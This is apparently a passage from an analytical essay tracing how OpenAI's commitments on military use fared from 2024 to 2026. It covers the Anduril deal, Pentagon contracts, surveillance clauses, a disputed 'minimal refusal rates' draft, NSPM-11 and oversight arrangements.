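Probasco's view fits the October statement better than it fits the Anduril deal. Most of what OpenAI had proposed in October, such as translation and logistics, was support work that every large organisation does. The Anduril deal carries more risk, because a mistake about an approaching aircraft can kill people. Defense One noted that researchers had warned about the accuracy of language models in military settings. Training on Anduril's data might improve accuracy, but the companies published no test results with the announcement.

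Gadjo Sevilla, an analyst at the research firm eMarketer, told GZERO Media that military work could be lucrative for AI companies, and that winning the armed forces' trust could help them persuade other customers that their products were safe.

### Meta and Anthropic

OpenAI's rivals were making similar moves. On 4 November Meta opened its Llama models to American national security agencies and their contractors. Llama's licence had prohibited military use. *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* (Meyer, 2024) describes some of the planned uses: Oracle was adapting Llama to help technicians diagnose aircraft faults, and the contractor Scale AI was adapting it for "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities".

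Three days later Anthropic and Palantir announced they would offer Claude models to American intelligence and defence agencies through Amazon's cloud. The system could handle information classified up to "secret", according to *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI*.

Meta's reasons were also similar to OpenAI's. Eleven days after OpenAI's statement, Nick Clegg, Meta's policy chief, argued in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024) that responsible use of Llama would strengthen global security and help the United States in the AI race. However, Clegg was also promoting Meta's practice of letting people download its models. Demand was growing as well. According to a Brookings Institution analysis cited by GZERO Media, yearly spending on military AI contracts rose from $355 million to $4.6 billion in the year to August 2023.

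OpenAI dropped its ban on military use ten months before Meta made an exception to its own, but by December all three companies were seeking the same customers. Scale AI's work with Llama was arguably closer to attacking an enemy than anything OpenAI had announced. So the main explanation for the Anduril deal is not something peculiar to OpenAI, such as its restructuring.

*Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* reports that Anduril was already on Meta's list of partners. This gives some support to the executives' claim that military AI would advance without them, though they were talking about authoritarian states, not Meta. If OpenAI had turned Anduril down, Anduril could still have used Llama, but its system might have been worse at stopping drones without OpenAI's models and expertise.

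## Which of its commitments held in 2025 and 2026?

Between June 2025 and November 2026 OpenAI became a direct supplier to the Pentagon. It kept its promise to review security work and published much more detailed rules than it had in 2024, but it also loosened the rule against harm for customers it approves. The main events were:

- June 2025: The Pentagon gave OpenAI a two-year contract to build prototypes. The $200 million in the headlines was a ceiling. The Pentagon paid $2 million up front, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI bags $200M Pentagon contract to explore defense industry AI applications* (2025).
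- 9 February 2026: OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for using AI on unclassified work. It went live on 31 August.
- 27 February 2026: OpenAI signed a contract to supply models on the Pentagon's classified networks (the 2026 agreement). The two sides amended it in early March.
- 5 June 2026: President Donald Trump rescinded NSM-25, the memorandum OpenAI had welcomed in its statement, and replaced it with his own, NSPM-11.
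- 8 July 2026: OpenAI published its "Principles for National Security Partnerships" (the 2026 Principles).
- 20 November 2026: OpenAI's current usage policies took effect.

### Weapons and harm

The Pentagon said the 2025 contract covered "both warfighting and enterprise domains". OpenAI's post discussed health care for military families, purchasing data and cyber defence, and The American Bazaar (2025) noted that it left out the word "warfighting". The Pentagon's description seems to have been more accurate. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of records that the outlet sued to obtain. The records show that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", and the contracts mention refining models for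 intelligence analysis and autonomous systems.

OpenAI said that every use under the contract had to follow its usage policies, which in June 2025 still required customers not to "develop or use weapons". On paper, the 2024 commitment therefore held for the first large contract it covered, though the later texts are more complicated.

| Text | What it says about weapons and harm |
|---|---|
| Statement, October 2024 | Nobody may use OpenAI's technology "to harm people, destroy property, or develop weapons" |
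| 2026 agreement | The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", but not to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| 2026 Principles | No categorical ban on targeting or on "offensive and defensive military operations", but people must exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force |
| Usage policies, November 2026 | No "weapons development, procurement, or use", but OpenAI may grant partners exceptions to "certain restrictions" |

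The usage policies are now stricter than the statement for ordinary customers and looser for approved partners. The current wording, which OpenAI had adopted by 29 October 2025, covers procurement, which the 2024 wording left unclear. OpenAI says it may make case-by-case exceptions and gives national security work as its example, but it does not list the restrictions it is willing to lift. The weapons ban is presumably among them, because the 2026 Principles allow some targeting, and choosing a missile's target is surely part of using it.

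In 2024 a project had to follow OpenAI's usage policies and then pass an internal review. Now a project that passes the review can be excused from part of the policies. Some limits still apply to everyone, including the ban on mass domestic surveillance and the requirement for human judgment in the use of force.

In the 2026 Principles, OpenAI also dropped the distinction between defensive and offensive work that it had relied on in the Anduril deal. It argued that the same capability can be either, depending on its purpose and context. That is true, and it was a good objection to the Anduril deal, but OpenAI responded by allowing more when it could have allowed less.

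The important question now is what counts as human judgment. OpenAI says human judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action", so long as people make informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and the other constraints. The 2026 Principles don't clearly rule out, for example, a commander sending a group of drones to destroy only tanks inside a ten-kilometre square for two hours, with nobody approving the individual shots. They would, however, require "heightened scrutiny" of the system.

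OpenAI took a harder position on its Pentagon work in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the department's new name. It sets three "red lines" that bar the use of OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, and for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The published clause on autonomous weapons is narrower than the red line, because it applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

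OpenAI supplies the models only through the cloud, and its better argument is that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device itself. A drone can't reach a distant data centre once an enemy has jammed its connection. Cloud-only supply limits what the Pentagon could do with the models whatever the contract means, but it wouldn't stop officers from using a cloud model to draw up a list of targets beforehand.

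Pentagon policy may also change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. OpenAI says this can't weaken its contract because the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today". The published contract text only partly supports this. It dates the directive to 25 January 2023 in a sentence about testing, but the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" with no date. OpenAI may have fixed the date in a clause it hasn't published.

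ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the product available to the most people (more than three million), has much more routine uses: planning, policy, logistics and administration. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that officials at both OpenAI and the Pentagon said they didn't want to use the portal's models for combat. One OpenAI official suggested using it to reconcile supply and maintenance updates, which is the kind of support work OpenAI proposed in 2024.

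### The review process

OpenAI kept the internal review and extended it. By 3 October 2025, its usage policies barred customers from using its services for national security or intelligence without its "review and approval". The current policies extend this requirement to law enforcement and to companies that give others direct access to OpenAI's models. That may help close the gap exposed in 2024, when Africa Command sought OpenAI tools through Microsoft. But approving a reseller is different from reviewing each of its customers, and OpenAI doesn't say how the rule applies to Microsoft.

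Reviewers also have better questions to ask under the 2026 Principles. Given a request to translate intercepted calls, they would accept intelligence work in general, then ask how close this system comes to the use of force and whether people can manage it effectively. They might still disagree about the answers.

OpenAI compares the process to common law, in which judges' decisions guide later cases, and says its decisions on particular projects will build up "a body of 'case law' over time". This is a sensible way to handle work that nobody can fully predict, and it answers the complaint that four vague values can't settle hard cases. But courts normally publish their judgments, so lawyers can spot a judge who treats similar cases differently. OpenAI promises to share its precedents "with the company", subject to legal and security obligations, but doesn't promise to show them to anyone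 else.

Outsiders can compare versions of the rules and sometimes obtain parts of a contract, but they can't see how many projects OpenAI has rejected, which exceptions it has granted or who made the decisions. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) says the national security expert David Kris gave independent judgment while the company developed the principles, and that staff attended listening sessions. It doesn't mention a role for Kris in judging projects.

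### Which governments qualify

The 2026 Principles add a test for which allies qualify, which the statement lacked. An alliance with the United States "is not enough on its own", and strategic alignment may count but can't be decisive. OpenAI will also consider democratic governance, human rights, oversight, the strength of the country's legal framework and the project's risks. It may suspend or end a partnership if a government's conduct remains inconsistent with the principles.

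This partly answers the employees who had pointed out during the Anduril dispute that Washington also arms authoritarian allies. OpenAI could still work with such a government, but it would need a reason beyond the alliance. The partners it named in July 2026 don't test this rule much, because the work is cyber defence and they include Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France and Germany, which are all democracies. A much better test would be a monarchy that hosts an American base asking for help to watch dissidents.

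OpenAI treats the United States differently from other countries. It calls the country its "home jurisdiction" and says it has a "practical and civic reason" to work with it. Some difference makes sense, since OpenAI can hardly avoid American law. But the 2024 argument depended on democracies restraining themselves, and OpenAI seems least likely to question the eligibility of the US government, its largest security customer.

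### Surveillance and "all lawful purposes"

The surveillance terms came out of a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic had refused to supply them for classified networks without contractual bans on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 27 February, Altman said OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). He announced OpenAI's deal the same day, hours after the administration labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". OpenAI therefore needed terms that it could present as firm limits and that the Pentagon could accept as ordinary law, which probably explains why the original clauses rely so heavily on existing statutes.

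Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, made the main legal objection in *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026). US agencies can lawfully buy data about Americans from brokers. A single record, such as a phone's location on one day, reveals little, but a model could combine millions of records into detailed accounts of people's lives. If that is lawful, a contract for "all lawful purposes" might allow it, even if most people would call it mass surveillance.

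OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan replied to one critic that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to collect or analyse such data at scale. She was wrong about the Pentagon's practice. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* notes that the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' location data without a warrant, with its lawyers' approval.

OpenAI then amended the contract on 2 March. The amendment, which OpenAI published, bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Under its terms, the Pentagon understands this to cover "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with commercially acquired personal data. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, said the amendment was "a significant improvement" where surveillance was concerned, but noted that it did not address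 autonomous weapons (Nolan, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, 2026).

I̶n̶ practice, much depends on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate".

Suppose the Pentagon buys location records for every phone that passed through a foreign port, and asks the model to find an arms smuggler. Thousands of the phones belong to American tourists. Officials could say they meant to track only the smuggler. A former Pentagon official who worked on military AI told The Intercept that the word "intentional" was a "get out of jail free card". Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would count compiling dossiers from databases as "surveillance". The worry is reasonable, though Carson isn't a neutral critic, because he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

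OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the models without a new agreement. That would prevent many of the most likely abuses. But the two clauses OpenAI published on 2 March don't contain this exclusion, and Carson doubted that it was anywhere in the contract.

Even on a generous reading, the red line protects only Americans. The 2026 Principles extend it to other countries by ruling out a government's mass surveillance of people within its own jurisdiction. They don't rule out US surveillance of foreigners abroad, though they do rule out helping with war crimes and gross violations of human rights. In 2024 OpenAI promised to "protect individual rights" without saying whose. On surveillance, at least, the protection it now offers is narrower than many readers would have expected.

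### Who can hold OpenAI and the Pentagon to the terms?

OpenAI called for oversight in 2024 but has published only a few clauses of the 2026 agreement. When a critic asked for more, Mulligan replied, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you." Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, told The Intercept that only releasing the contract would clear things up. Parts of a contract for classified networks may need to stay secret, but publishing a definition of "surveillance" seems unlikely to help an enemy.

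The Intercept's lawsuit produced another part of the agreement, dated 27 February. The government blacked out its entire "System Oversight" section. The document also says OpenAI's engineers will help officials use the system and can work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. OpenAI presents its cleared staff as a safeguard. They may notice misuse that staff in San Francisco would miss, but it is awkward for them to police a customer's project when their job is to make it succeed.

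The same lawsuit led to a dispute over how often the models should refuse requests. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes a contract document that defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as national security models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said the document was a Pentagon draft, and that it had rejected the wording and "never agreed" to such language. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase was not in any active contract with OpenAI.

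The government's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, withdrew that hours later, and said days afterwards that it was not the final version. A separate paper shows that OpenAI agreed to some version of the document on 6 February. The later contract keeps the heading about Mission Models, but the text below it is redacted. OpenAI's denial is specific and the Pentagon supports it, so the clause probably isn't in force. Publishing the correct page would settle the matter, but neither side had given it to The Intercept.

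Fewer refusals could serve a legitimate purpose. A supply officer, for example, may need a chatbot that will discuss ammunition. But Heidy Khlaaf thought the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". Refusals matter more here than in an ordinary contract because OpenAI relies on its "safety stack", the filters and other controls around its models, to enforce the red lines.

NSPM-11 makes this kind of enforcement harder. Trump ordered agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack and can update its filters. If a new filter blocked requests that the Pentagon considered lawful, officials might call that degrading the system. Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official, describes the order as a ban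 on "kill switches" in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Horowitz. He says the order leaves open who decides what the military may lawfully do with AI.

OpenAI could also terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke it. That threat is weaker because the Pentagon had agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks by May 2026, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. NSPM-11 also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

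So far, OpenAI's staff and the public have been the clearest check on the company. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that hundreds of employees at the two companies urged their employers to refuse the Pentagon's demands. After OpenAI's Pentagon deal, Leo Gao, who works on alignment at OpenAI, accused the company of "window dressing", according to Fortune (2026). Altman admitted that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and the surveillance amendment followed within days of the signing. When employees objected to the Anduril deal in 2024, he stood by it, and there is no sign that they won any change to its terms.

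Caitlin Kalinowski resigned a few days after the amendment, writing that surveillance without judicial oversight and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" had "deserved more deliberation than they got". She did not object to all military work, and wrote in public posts quoted by Michigan Public that AI had "an important role in national security". OpenAI later stressed that she had run hardware and operations within its robotics division, not the whole division, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026). Her complaint was about process, though, and Altman had already conceded that the company "shouldn't have rushed".

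OpenAI later responded by offering to help official watchdogs. *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), published on 18 August, promises them $5 million in training, technical support and credits for OpenAI products over the next year. OpenAI also plans to test tools that would let reviewers examine what officials asked a model, what it answered and how the answer affected a decision. In the case of the intercepted call, an inspector could check whether the officer had read the original conversation or only the model's summary.

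That fills a gap in the statement. OpenAI now says that elected officials and public institutions, not OpenAI, should oversee the government. The watchdogs would control the evidence and findings, and only authorised officials would see them. If an inspector discovered that the Pentagon had crossed a red line, the public, and perhaps even OpenAI, might therefore never find out.
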